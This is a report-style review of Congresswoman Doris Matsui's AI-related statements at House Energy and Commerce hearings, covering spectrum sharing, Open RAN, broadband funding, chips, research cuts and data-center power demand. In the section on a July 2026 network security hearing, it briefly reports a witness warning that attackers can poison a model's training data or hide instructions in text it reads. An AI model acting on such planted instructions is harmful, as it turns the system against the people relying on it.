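# Doris Matsui's statements on artificial intelligence in House Energy and Commerce hearings

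## Matsui's role and the record of her statements

Doris Matsui is a Democratic member of the U.S. House of Representatives from Sacramento, California. She is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House subcommittee that oversees communications and technology. The subcommittee is part of the Committee on Energy and Commerce, which covers energy, health care, telecommunications and consumer protection. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, told members in June 2025 that its jurisdiction covers "almost every layer of the AI tech stack," from electric power to fiber-optic cable. Matsui has used the committee's hearings to press for broadband construction, for chips and research, and for what she calls guardrails, which are rules that make AI developers and users prevent harm.

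### Her seat in Congress and on the committee

Matsui, 82, was born in a camp where the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. She entered Congress in 2005 after winning a special election for the seat her husband had held until his death. In November 2026 she defeated another Democrat, Mai Vang, a 41-year-old Sacramento City Council member who argued for generational change, because California allows two candidates of the same party to meet in a general election. The Associated Press called the race on November 10, a week after polling day (*Democrat Doris Matsui wins reelection to U.S. House*, 2026), and CBS News projected the same result.

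Her party also won the House. As of November 22, it had at least 258 of the 435 seats, the largest majority since 1992 (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). Democrats will therefore run Energy and Commerce from January 2027, Keith reported in the trade outlet Broadband Breakfast (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026).

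That ends Matsui's time as ranking member, since the title belongs to the minority. Her next role was still undecided in mid-November, when Keith (2026) wrote in *Matsui Puts Broadband Affordability, FCC Accountability at Center of Next Congress* that she "could take the gavel" of the subcommittee. She is the obvious candidate, having been its top Democrat for four years. As chair, she would decide what the subcommittee holds hearings on instead of responding to an agenda set by the other party. Keith reported two priorities for her, broadband affordability and holding the Trump administration to account. AI is not one of them, although Matsui's own case for AI relies heavily on broadband.

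Matsui has been the subcommittee's ranking member since she was voted into the position on January 27, 2023, after two Congresses as its vice chair (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, *Matsui Voted Ranking Member of House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee*, 2023). Her office announced on January 15, 2025 that her Democratic colleagues had reelected her. She still held the position on July 22, 2026, when she addressed a hearing on network security and connectivity (Matsui, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, 2026).

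Matsui's other subcommittee assignment has been energy. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats list that panel as Energy, Climate, and Grid Security in the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), and Greater Sacramento's *Doris Matsui*, a profile from a regional development group, mentions a grid security seat. The panel is now called Energy. Legisletter's *Doris Matsui* lists her on two subcommittees in the 119th Congress, Energy and Communications and Technology. Outside the committee, she is vice chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, according to a July 2025 release from the Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui. Her office also described her in 2023 as a co-chair of the caucus on spectrum, the radio frequencies that wireless services share.

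Accounts differ on whether Matsui authored or co-authored the CHIPS Act, the part of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act that subsidizes semiconductors. Her office called her a co-author of legislation that secured $52.7 billion in a 2023 release, while Greater Sacramento credits her with authoring the CHIPS for America Act and gives the figure as $52 billion. "Co-authored" is the safer word because it comes from her own office, which had reason to claim more.

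### How a hearing produces a record

A hearing opens with statements from the party leaders. When Matsui's subcommittee met on AI in communications on June 4, 2025, the subcommittee chairman, Richard Hudson of North Carolina, spoke first, followed by Matsui, Guthrie, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the full committee. These statements are short and mostly scripted, and members sometimes read them for one another. At a hearing of the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade two weeks earlier, John Joyce read Guthrie's statement and Kim Schrier read Pallone's. Jan Schakowsky, the ranking member there, gave the rest of her time to Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

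Witnesses testify next. Each member then has five minutes for questions and answers, so a member who begins with a long speech leaves less time for testimony.

After a hearing, members send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record, which the committee prints with the answers in the official transcript. All four witnesses at the June 4 hearing answered some. Their replies begin on page 192 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), the transcript of that hearing. The table of contents lists the replies by witness and does not name the members who asked, so finding Matsui's written questions requires looking through the pages themselves.

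The same volume includes outside documents that members entered into the record by unanimous consent, and these can mislead a reader who searches for Matsui's name. For example, the transcript contains letters that the National Multifamily Housing Council and the Wireless Infrastructure Association each addressed to "Mr. Hudson and Ms. Matsui" on June 3, 2025. The views in these letters are the associations' and not necessarily hers.

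Who may speak at a hearing depends on the panel. At a full committee hearing, every member can question witnesses, but only the chair and ranking member of the full committee give opening statements, so Matsui has only her five minutes for questions. At a subcommittee hearing, the subcommittee's own members take part, along with the chair and ranking member of the full committee, who sit on every subcommittee ex officio. Other committee members may also attend. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the transcript of the May 21, 2025 hearing, lists three members from outside the subcommittee as "also present": Joyce, Earl Carter of Georgia and Jennifer McClellan of Virginia.

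Matsui had no seat there either, and her name is not on the list of those present. She could have attended, as McClellan did, but her absence shows little because members often have conflicting duties. Guthrie arrived late on June 4 because a hearing on robocalls was under way two floors above. Still, the committee's main 2025 hearing on AI regulation contains nothing from her, and its witnesses were not answering her.

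At markups, unlike hearings, members amend bills and vote on them without a panel of witnesses. The committee voted at a markup on the state AI moratorium, the ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws that the House passed in May 2025, before it held the hearings of May 21 and June 4. On May 21, Trahan complained that Republicans on the committee had forced the ban through in the middle of the night the week before.

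### The committee's AI hearings since 2023

| Date | Hearing | Panel | Matsui's role | Did she speak? | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 18, 2023 | Safeguarding data and AI (subject only) | A subcommittee | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Title of a video clip |
| Nov. 14, 2023 | Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications | Communications and Technology | Ranking member | Yes | Prepared statement; law firm's summary |
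| Nov. 29, 2023 | AI in health care (subject only) | A subcommittee | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Title of a video clip |
| Dec. 13, 2023 | Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation | Full committee | Member | In questioning, if at all | Official hearing page; staff memo |
| Feb. 12, 2025 | AI in Manufacturing | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Not a member | Not confirmed | Third-party list |
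| Apr. 9, 2025 | Converting Energy into Intelligence | Full committee | Member | In questioning, if at all | Unofficial transcript; press notice |
| May 21, 2025 | AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Not a member | Not listed as present | Printed transcript |
| June 4, 2025 | AI in the Everyday | Communications and Technology | Ranking member | Yes | Printed transcript; prepared statement |
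| Sept. 3, 2025 | Uses of AI in health care (long title, paraphrased) | Health | Not a member | Not confirmed | Official list of hearings |
| Nov. 18, 2025 | Innovation with Integrity (AI chatbots) | Oversight and Investigations | Not a member | Not confirmed | Official notice |
| Dec. 17, 2025 | Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology | Oversight and Investigations | Not a member | Not confirmed | Official recap |
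| Apr. 29, 2026 | AI and the Grid | Energy | Member | Not confirmed | Official notice; third-party list |
| June 30, 2026 | American Global Competitiveness at 250 (partly on AI) | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Not a member | Not confirmed | Official hearing page |

The two firm entries for Matsui are both from hearings of her own subcommittee, where the ranking member routinely gives an opening statement. The record is less certain for the hearing on December 13, 2023. Axios (2023) described it as the first time the full committee would meet to discuss AI, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a memo from the Republican staff, lists officials from the Energy and Commerce departments among the witnesses. The opening statement posted with the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Leveraging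 Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation* (2023) is Pallone's. In June 2025, Guthrie also spoke of the committee's first full hearing on the opportunities and risks of AI. He was listing that year's work, so he presumably meant the April 9 hearing, which was announced in Broadband Breakfast's *House to Hold Hearing on AI, Infrastructure, and U.S. Global Competitiveness*.

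The rows for 2023 are incomplete. The October 18 and November 29 dates come from the titles of clips on a video repost site. The site also lists *chair rodgers opening remarks at full committee hearing on ai (12.13.23)*, which is only a lead. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, chaired the committee then. Benton Institute's *Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications* (2023) counts November 14 as the third hearing in a series on health care, telecommunications, emerging technologies and energy. The table has only one earlier date, so one hearing is missing, and energy is the sector without a date. If the missing hearing was the one on energy, it probably belonged to Matsui's other subcommittee, which makes it the most useful gap to fill.

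The entries for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come mainly from POPVOX's *Committee on Energy and Commerce*, a third-party list that runs from January 2025 to June 4, 2026. This report has no comparable list for 2024, so the lack of rows for that year does not mean there were no hearings. Official pages support several later entries. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) announced the chatbot hearing, and its *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) confirms the biosecurity hearing. The committee's *Energy and Commerce Weekly Look Ahead* (2026) lists the April 2026 hearing on power demand. The video of that hearing is worth checking because Matsui sits on the Energy Subcommittee. The June 30, 2026 entry comes from the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250* (2026).

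Which hearings to count as AI hearings is a judgment call. On September 3, 2026, the Environment Subcommittee considered drinking-water bills, including one meant to keep the cost of serving data centers off household water bills, according to its chairman's statement from the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That hearing was about water, with AI in the background. A list built from hearing titles will also miss anything Matsui said about AI at hearings on other subjects, which is harder to fix. Her subcommittee held many such hearings, on wireless technology, network security and the thirtieth anniversary of the Telecommunications Act.

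### How far to trust each source

The committee's printed transcript is the best single source, but it contains mistakes. For June 4, 2025, it can be checked against Matsui's prepared remarks. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Matsui (2025) planned to accuse the Trump administration of weakening AI infrastructure by freezing federal "broadband funding." The transcript has "broadcasting funding" instead.

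She almost certainly meant broadband. The next paragraph of the speech is about fiber networks, and the one after that is about the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a federal fund of about $42 billion for extending high-speed internet. She doesn't mention broadcasters anywhere else in the speech. Either she misspoke or a transcriber misheard her, and only the recording would show which. But someone who read only the transcript could fairly conclude that she was defending money for radio and television.

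Other differences are smaller. The printed text has "safe guardrails" where the prepared text has "guardrails," and it has states serving "in laboratories of democracy" instead of "as." In one place it has "as" instead of "us," which makes the sentence meaningless. These look like speaking or transcription errors. Matsui may have changed "not just the few" to "not just a few" as she spoke, but the difference is insignificant. Each paragraph makes the same argument in both versions, so the prepared text is the better guide to her wording for June 4, while the transcript confirms that she delivered the statement.

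This close match gives some reason to trust the prepared text of the November 14, 2023 statement, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Matsui, 2023), which is the main source for that statement. The text cannot prove that she read every line, and it omits her questions and the witnesses' replies. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee’s Communications and Technology Subcommittee Holds Hearing* (2023), places her at the hearing and reports that she applauded President Biden's executive order on AI and that Rodgers criticized it. Because the summary is a paraphrase, it can show who took which side but is not a source for quotations.

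Official transcripts are also published slowly. The one for the May 21, 2025 hearing has a 2026 imprint. The plain-text versions online have a placeholder for a missing image instead of each member's prepared statement, so the copy on the committee Democrats' website is useful.

Until official transcripts appear, Tech Policy Press, a news outlet on technology and politics, provides unofficial ones. In a note above its transcript of a different hearing, a joint House and Senate session on AI and economic growth, the editors describe the text as lightly edited and ask readers to check the official video before quoting anyone. The outlet's transcript of the April 9, 2025 hearing is reliable for the general sense of an exchange, but exact quotations from it should be checked against the audio, since even a transcript published by the committee can have "broadcasting" in place of "broadband."

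Lists and notices are useful for dates and titles, but they show only that the committee scheduled a hearing, not who attended. Their counts can also be wrong. The POPVOX page reports 80 hearings and no markups, yet dozens of entries in the list below that count begin with the word "Markup."

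## AI in communications networks and access to broadband

Matsui argues that AI can make communications networks faster and more reliable, and that people without a good connection will miss out on what AI offers. Both claims were already in her prepared opening statement for November 14, 2023, in which she praised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for exploring AI in networks and warned that AI could determine who succeeds in the 21st-century economy. Republicans mostly agree with her about networks, but the argument about access has become a dispute over roughly $45 billion in federal broadband money.

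### Sharing the airwaves

Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments have usually reserved each band of spectrum for particular users. This wastes a lot of spectrum. For example, a band reserved for naval radar goes unused where there are no ships.

Matsui argued in 2023 that the country has to manage radio spectrum more nimbly because it is limited and demand for it keeps growing. She pointed to the FCC's interest in devices that manage their own transmissions. In principle, such a device checks for other signals before it transmits, picks a frequency that nobody nearby is using, and gives up that frequency when a user with priority appears.

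The hard part is recognizing the priority user in time. In written testimony in June 2025, Jim Shea, the chief executive of DeepSig, which sells AI software for wireless networks, said that engineers using older methods need weeks or months to write code for each new type of signal. DeepSig instead trains a model on examples, and the model can learn a new signal in hours. It continuously monitors and classifies signals, from handheld radios to radar. When it detects a military radar, it alerts the commercial network, which either vacates the frequency or steers its beams away from the radar.

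Phone companies already share one band, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, with radars on Navy ships. The bands now under discussion have military users on the ground and in the air that move much faster than ships. Shea told Earl Carter, a Georgia Republican, that earlier sharing systems took perhaps minutes to adjust, while AI could read the airwaves in milliseconds.

After the hearing, Matsui asked Shea in writing how AI could make the most of a "balanced spectrum plan." Shea (2025) gave three answers in *Additional Questions for the Record from the Honorable Doris Matsui*. First, faster sensing makes spectrum sharing possible. Second, AI can learn patterns, such as the rise in phone traffic at commuting time, predict when radars or emergency services will need a band, and adjust power, beam direction and frequencies accordingly. Third, future 6G equipment could learn to shape its signals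 for the available bandwidth and its surroundings.

All these claims come from a man selling the product. He put its speed advantage at up to 1,000 times in his June 4 testimony but at 100 times in his written answer of June 27. Neither document gives a rate of missed detections, which the Navy would probably ask about first.

Shea also did not address the word "balanced," which is the point of policy disagreement. Good sensing strengthens the case for sharing bands, but a phone company would usually rather have a band to itself. The Trump administration has put much of its effort into finding spectrum for commercial use. Arielle Roth runs the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that manages the federal government's spectrum and also runs BEAD. In *Written Statement of Arielle Roth*, Roth (2026) told Matsui's subcommittee on June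 30, 2026 that the agency was working to identify 500 megahertz for commercial use and was studying the 7 gigahertz band for full-power licensed service. She did not mention AI sensing, and neither did Matsui in her opening statement that day. Matsui asked for a spectrum summit so that the United States and its allies arrive with a common position at the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference, which China is hosting in Shanghai.

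### Open RAN and AI-RAN

A radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the rest of the network. Carriers traditionally bought the whole system from one supplier, and the parts worked only with each other. Open RAN standards let carriers mix equipment from different makers. Matsui has promoted these standards for years, partly through the Public Wireless Supply Chain Innovation Fund, a $1.5 billion grant program that NTIA runs.

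On June 4, 2025, Matsui asked Shea and Ronnie Vasishta, who heads NVIDIA's telecom business, how Open RAN would help the country use AI in the next generation of networks. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, Vasishta said that Open RAN had let new companies into the industry but had struggled to compete with proprietary systems. He proposed AI-RAN, which builds AI into the open standards and runs it on the same computers that process the radio signals. Carriers could then add features, or move to a new generation of wireless, by updating software instead of replacing equipment.

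NVIDIA makes the kind of processors that such a network would run on, so his enthusiasm for AI-RAN should carry somewhat less weight. That caution doesn't apply to his admission about Open RAN, since he had no obvious reason to volunteer it to one of Open RAN's main supporters in Congress.

Shea's answer was more concrete. When DeepSig was starting out, the big equipment vendors were willing to talk but would not give it access to their code. With Open RAN, and with help from Intel and later NVIDIA, the company built two working 5G base stations at its headquarters. This is decent evidence that open standards let a small supplier enter the market, but it doesn't show that carriers will buy what the supplier makes. DeepSig had also received three grants from the fund Matsui was praising.

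Guthrie spoke next and said Matsui had just asked his first question, adding, "So we think alike." Republicans became interested in Open RAN mainly because of competition with China. Vasishta had testified that no American company makes wireless network equipment, and that the only other company pursuing AI-native networks was Huawei of China. Matsui's reasons, a more diverse supply chain and national security, are nearly the same. When Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, asked Shea what Congress could do for a small company like his, he told her to keep pushing Open RAN.

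The policy has continued under the new administration and now involves more AI. In June 2026, Roth said NTIA would open applications in July for the fund's last $53 million. The money would be used to explore a complete AI-native 6G system that American companies could export.

### Why broadband matters to Matsui's case for AI

The access argument also goes back to the 2023 hearing, where one witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, made it at length. In her written testimony (*Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, 2023), she called the digital divide and the use of AI connected ideas and noted that 8.3 million homes and businesses lacked high-speed broadband as of May 2023.

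Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Witnesses Disagree on AI for Broadband Maps* (2023), the trade press account of the hearing, does not give Matsui's questions either. It reports a dispute over whether AI could correct the broadband maps used to direct federal grants. Courtney Lang of the tech trade group ITI thought a model could use past data to identify buildings that the maps probably describe correctly. Turner Lee objected that rural data is sparse and poor. If she is right, the model would be least reliable where the maps most need fixing.

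By June 2025, Matsui was accusing President Trump of sabotaging BEAD, and she called universal connectivity "the building block for universal AI access." She said that states had nearly finished their work, but that the administration had kept the program "on ice" for almost six months while threatening rule changes that would undo it. The administration had also cancelled nearly $3 billion in digital equity grants, which pay for training and devices, and had tried to cancel California's $70 million share.

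Matsui overstated how long Trump had been in office. Her Democratic colleague Darren Soto pointed out at the same hearing that it had been 135 days, or about four and a half months. Her "tens of millions" of Americans without high-speed internet is also a little high, since 8.3 million homes and businesses, at about two and a half people each, comes to around 20 million people. Her figure for the grants was closer to the $2.75 billion Congress had provided.

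Matsui had a friendlier exchange with Chip Pickering, a former congressman from Mississippi who runs INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include fiber builders, satellite operators and AI companies. She asked him why rural fiber was so critical for AI innovation. He replied that connectivity means jobs, education and health care, whether in rural Mississippi or in her own urban district. When she said that states were ready and waiting, he agreed that the money should move faster.

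This is a good case for broadband, but it has little to do with AI. Matsui had asked about networks for "AI-driven data centers, networks, and homes," which have quite different needs. Pickering told Guthrie that the head of one member company expected fiber capacity into data centers to grow sixfold in five years. But BEAD is mainly for connecting homes and businesses, and Pickering asked Congress to make long-distance fiber between data centers eligible for BEAD money, which implies that it wasn't already. A person typing questions to a chatbot at home uses very little bandwidth.

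The better argument for fiber is that future uses of AI may need its capacity. Vasishta expects networks to carry AI traffic from robots, smart glasses and driverless cars. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, the witness most sympathetic to the Democrats, said that fiber leaves room for AI uses that need more capacity. He compared the choice to rural electrification, when the country did not settle for a second-class technology. Nobody at the hearing said how much capacity a household will need for AI, or when, though the choice between fiber and a cheaper technology depends a good deal on that.

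Matsui's point about the grants is even less precise. She said that cancelling them weakened the "AI workforce," but the people she named as losing out were rural residents, seniors, people with disabilities and veterans. Teaching retirees to use the internet safely is worthwhile, and Ramzanali described a planned program in rural Kentucky that would have included some AI training, but such programs will not produce many AI engineers. Her examples better support a claim about who gets to use AI.

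### What happened to BEAD and the grants

Everyone at the June 2025 hearing wanted BEAD to move faster. Matsui wanted the states' existing plans approved, while Republicans such as Erin Houchin of Indiana wanted to remove costly requirements and drop the preference for fiber. NTIA adopted the Republican approach later that month.

Roth made the administration's case a year later. She said the program she inherited was weighed down with red tape and social mandates that the law did not require. Under the new rules, providers using any technology could compete if they met the performance standards, and NTIA favored low cost. Nearly 4 million homes and businesses would get service at an average cost of $4,765 per location, 62 percent by fiber, 24 percent by satellite and most of the rest by fixed wireless. The program would have more than $21 billion left over. According to Inside Towers' *BEAD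 Funding Frustrations Show During NTIA Hearing*, Hudson argued that the Biden administration had run BEAD for three years and produced only confusion and delay.

He has a point about the three years, but Matsui was right that new rules would cause delays. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *C&T Subcommittee Holds Hearing on NTIA Oversight* (2026), Hudson listed as an achievement that every state had run a new round of bidding. Roth celebrated one of the program's first connections in Nebraska in May 2026, almost a year after the restructuring. The provider used fixed wireless and connected customers within months of approval, well within the four years Congress allows. Fiber usually takes longer to build, so this supports Roth's argument about speed but doesn't address Matsui's about capacity. Close to a million locations, or 24 percent, will get satellite service.

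The sharper dispute in 2026 was over the leftover broadband money, which the administration calls savings. In June, April McClain Delaney of Maryland and three other House members said withholding it was unlawful, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Press Commerce over Withholding of Billions in Broadband Funds* (2026). Matsui holds that Congress provided the money because people also need to be able to afford service and know how to use it. NTIA postponed announcing its plans from March to June and then to sometime in the summer, according to *Nondeployment Funds Still in Limbo* on the consultant's blog POTs and PANs.

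At the June 30 hearing, Matsui asked Roth whether states would lose access to the broadband funds over their AI laws, as an executive order had threatened. Roth said there was a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI but that she had made no final decision, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Matsui has similarly said that broadband and AI go hand in hand.

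On September 3, NTIA finally announced a new round of construction grants for places that earlier rounds had missed. By then it had approved every state's final plan, though California's and Illinois's still needed clearance from another federal agency (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that NTIA would not soon issue guidance on training, devices and affordability, the uses Matsui cares most about. States were still waiting for it at the end of the month, when senators pressed the agency again (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

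The digital equity grants may partly return. Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA ‘On Track’ for December Digital Equity Funding Round* that the government told a federal judge in October it was on track to open a new funding round in December. A new round does not restore the old awards, so California may have to compete again for the money for its cancelled project, which Matsui said in June would have helped more than 500,000 households.

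### AI in the July 2026 network security hearing

Matsui's opening statement on July 22, 2026 was mostly about broadband maps, rural service and school cybersecurity, but its passage on AI went further than anything she had said about networks before. She welcomed a proposal to study how AI could spot malware and attacks in real time. She also called for strong guardrails on both open-source and proprietary models, especially in communications networks and other critical systems. The guardrails she listed were rigorous testing, cybersecurity standards, transparency and clear accountability when systems fail.

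In 2023 Matsui had presented AI in networks mainly as a way to make better use of the airwaves. Now she also treated it as a component that could fail or let an attacker in. The hearing's AI witness, former White House technology adviser Lindsay Gorman, gave reasons for that concern. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *AI, Cybersecurity, and the Expanding Threat Landscape* (2026), Gorman warned that AI systems bring their own weaknesses. For example, attackers can corrupt the data a model learns from or hide instructions in the material it reads. Gorman also wanted future networks to use AI to automate their defenses.

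According to Wiley, members of both parties shared the concern, and several asked about open models from Chinese companies, which anyone can download and run. Matsui's list is hardest to apply to these models, because a phone company that installs one may have no contract with its developer and no practical way to hold the developer to account. Matsui did not say whether the developer or the network operator would have the duty to test. Gorman told the subcommittee that Congress would have to make AI cybersecurity standards mandatory.

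## Chips, energy and federal research

On April 9, 2025, the full committee held a hearing on energy for AI. Matsui argued that the Trump administration was putting at risk the chip factories, research and expert staff that Congress had already paid for. Republicans at the hearing were more worried about how to build enough power plants in time.

Matsui spent her five minutes on the CHIPS Act, cuts to research and federal staff, and an Energy Department office that helps pay for new energy technologies.

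### Chip factories and tariffs

In *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the official transcript of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, Matsui said that the CHIPS Act was "working as intended." She said that about $50 billion of public money had drawn $450 billion of investment from the semiconductor industry, but that Trump had threatened to abandon the program and his tariffs were raising the cost of aluminum, steel, semiconductors and electronics. She asked two witnesses how dismantling or delaying the program would affect American competitiveness in AI: Manish Bhatia, who runs global operations at the memory-chip maker Micron, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

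Bhatia did not fully answer. He thanked Matsui for supporting the industry and described Micron's plan to invest more than $100 billion over 20 years. He also said the company was encouraged by a new executive order that created an accelerator for large projects, run through the Commerce Department's CHIPS office. Matsui interrupted to say that Bhatia didn't want any slowdown or pause, and he agreed.

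The only chipmaker on the panel praised the administration Matsui had just accused of sabotage, which was awkward for her. But his praise is weak evidence, because he was asking Congress to extend and expand an expiring tax credit for chip factories and had good reason not to antagonize either party. His agreement about pausing is also weak evidence, since Matsui supplied the words.

Matsui didn't bring up a better argument that Bhatia had given her in his opening statement. According to *Transcript* (Iyer, 2025), an unofficial text of the hearing, he said that American chipmakers pay 35 to 45 percent more to build and run factories at home than their Asian competitors do. That gap gives companies a strong reason to build in Asia unless somebody helps cover the difference.

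Schmidt said the country had made a mistake 25 years earlier by getting out of chipmaking, and that getting back in costs money. He said $10 billion of the $50 billion was for research on new kinds of packaging, the step that connects finished chips and encloses them for use, and the other $40 billion was for domestic production. He argued that the United States should control its own supply of the parts that "do the thinking" for national security reasons.

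Matsui gave no source for the $450 billion. Some of those factories might have been built without grants, and the tax credit Bhatia wanted to extend also helps pay for chip factories, so the grants alone did not spur all of the investment. The total may also include money that companies have promised but not yet spent. Micron's plan alone would be more than a fifth of it, and that plan runs for two decades. If much of the $450 billion is like that, the program had achieved less by April 2025 than her figure implies, but her warning would be stronger, because companies can still cancel what they haven't built.

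Matsui was wrong to include semiconductors in her list of goods subject to tariffs, but she had good support for her wider point that tariffs were making AI hardware more expensive. Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat who also criticized the tariffs, said that semiconductors were exempt but that the equipment and machinery for building and running data centers were not. Diana DeGette of Colorado entered into the record a Reuters report that Micron would add a tariff surcharge to some of its products that day. When she asked Bhatia to confirm it, he said only that the tariffs were an evolving situation and that Micron was talking to its customers.

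### Researchers and federal staff

Matsui then told Schmidt she was impressed by his written testimony on "innovation power," his term for government, companies and universities working together. In her summary, the government sets the direction, private firms drive innovation, and universities supply basic research and trained people. She said the administration was wrecking this arrangement by firing experts and destroying the public system for funding research. She added that more than 75 percent of American researchers surveyed were considering leaving the country.

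Matsui didn't name the survey, or say how many people had answered it or how the surveyors had found them. Those details matter because, if researchers chose whether to respond, the angriest were probably the most likely to do so, and the result would be weak evidence about everyone else. Considering a move is also much easier than making one. Matsui accurately said "surveyed," but a listener could easily have thought she meant that three quarters of all American researchers were close to leaving.

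Matsui asked David Turk, deputy secretary of energy under President Biden, whether dismantling public research and cutting the federal workforce was consistent with American leadership in AI. Turk called it "absolutely inconsistent" and a huge threat. He said the government had spent years building up talent at the Energy Department and its national laboratories and was now firing people haphazardly just when it needed them.

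That answer was unsurprising from a Biden appointee. Schmidt would have been the more interesting person to ask. Guthrie had called the hearing because of a talk Schmidt gave about his book, and Republicans treated Schmidt as an authority all day. Minutes before Matsui's turn, he had told Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, that the country must not slow down university research on AI. Later he told Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, that it was "insane" to keep the world's most talented AI researchers out of the country. Both remarks support Matsui, and Republicans had reason to believe him.

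Turk made the best argument for keeping federal experts when he told Jan Schakowsky that AI companies do not employ nuclear weapons specialists and shouldn't be expected to. The government therefore needs people to test whether a new model could help a terrorist build a weapon, and firing them leaves a gap that private money can't easily fill. The case is less clear for AI research in general. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, pointed out that industry dominates it, partly because computing costs so much.

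Federal laboratories still do AI work that few companies would take on. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican staff gave examples in a December 2023 memo. Argonne National Laboratory had developed AI tools that help grid operators with long-term forecasts, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was studying how AI could help predict and respond to wildfires. The staff also described the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data as valuable for developing AI. Matsui, a Democrat, made a similar point 16 months later.

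The administration later proposed significant cuts at several Commerce Department agencies in its fiscal 2026 budget request, according to the lawmaker who opened the hearing in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. The request is not binding, since Congress decides what to spend. At the April hearing, Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI data company Scale AI, had asked for adequate funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency. He wanted it to develop ways of measuring AI systems that other countries would adopt.

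### The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations

Matsui used the last of her time to ask Turk what was happening to the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations. Congress created the office in the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law of 2021 to help develop advanced nuclear power, hydrogen, carbon capture and long-duration energy storage. Demonstration funding supports projects between a working prototype and an ordinary commercial plant, when costs are high and lenders are wary.

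Turk said the office was among those the administration had "decimated the worst." As Guthrie tried to stop him for time, Turk kept talking and called the dismantling a travesty. He gave no figures for lost staff or cancelled projects. His answer is the opinion of a former official less than three months into the new administration, and it does not establish what the office finally lost.

This was probably her best question, because she picked technologies that Republicans like. Gary Palmer of Alabama, who spoke next, wanted small modular reactors, nuclear reactors small enough to build largely in factories, on the sites of closed coal and gas plants. Those sites already have transmission lines. Schmidt agreed and noted that the United States had no such reactors in operation. An office that helps develop advanced nuclear power is an obvious way to get the first ones built, but nobody made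 that connection before the hearing moved on.

Matsui did not ask aloud how much electricity data centers would need, the main subject of the hearing. She closed by saying she would submit other questions for the record. The witnesses' written answers are on pages 206 to 223 of the printed volume, but its table of contents doesn't name the questioners. The plain-text edition omits those pages, so searching it for Matsui's name cannot show whether those pages include her questions.

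### The Republican case for more power

Guthrie said the country already had the brainpower and capital to beat China in AI but lacked energy and the right regulation. Schmidt told the committee he thought data centers would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. His wording suggests that the second figure comes on top of the first, which would bring the total to 96 gigawatts, compared with about one gigawatt from an average American nuclear plant.

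Data centers consumed about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025). That is an average draw of about 20 gigawatts. Turk told the hearing that the share would rise to between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. If total U.S. electricity consumption had stayed at its 2023 level, that would mean roughly 10 to 35 more gigawatts on average. Schmidt's figure for 2027 is near the top of that range, and his figure for 2030 is far above it. The comparison is rough because a data center needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, not just an average one. A utility that planned for the wrong end of the range could leave its customers short of power or paying for unneeded power plants.

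Republicans drew two conclusions from numbers like these. The first was that existing plants should stay open. Bob Latta of Ohio, who chairs the Energy Subcommittee, said regional grid operators had all told his panel the same thing. Morgan Griffith of Virginia cited a forecast that plants with 115 gigawatts of capacity would retire over ten years while demand grew by more than 150 gigawatts. The retiring plants were the kind operators can turn on when needed, like the coal plant that opened in his district in 2012. Schmidt wanted more of every kind of energy but did not fully agree with Griffith on coal, which he expected natural gas to replace.

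The second conclusion was that permitting should be faster. Schmidt said new transmission lines take 18 years on average. Bhatia complained that Micron had to make similar filings with both New York and the federal government, although their requirements matched. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, raised a line between Oregon and Idaho that had been planned for almost 21 years. It would let each region use the other's spare power, because the Northwest needs the most electricity in winter and the mountain states in summer.

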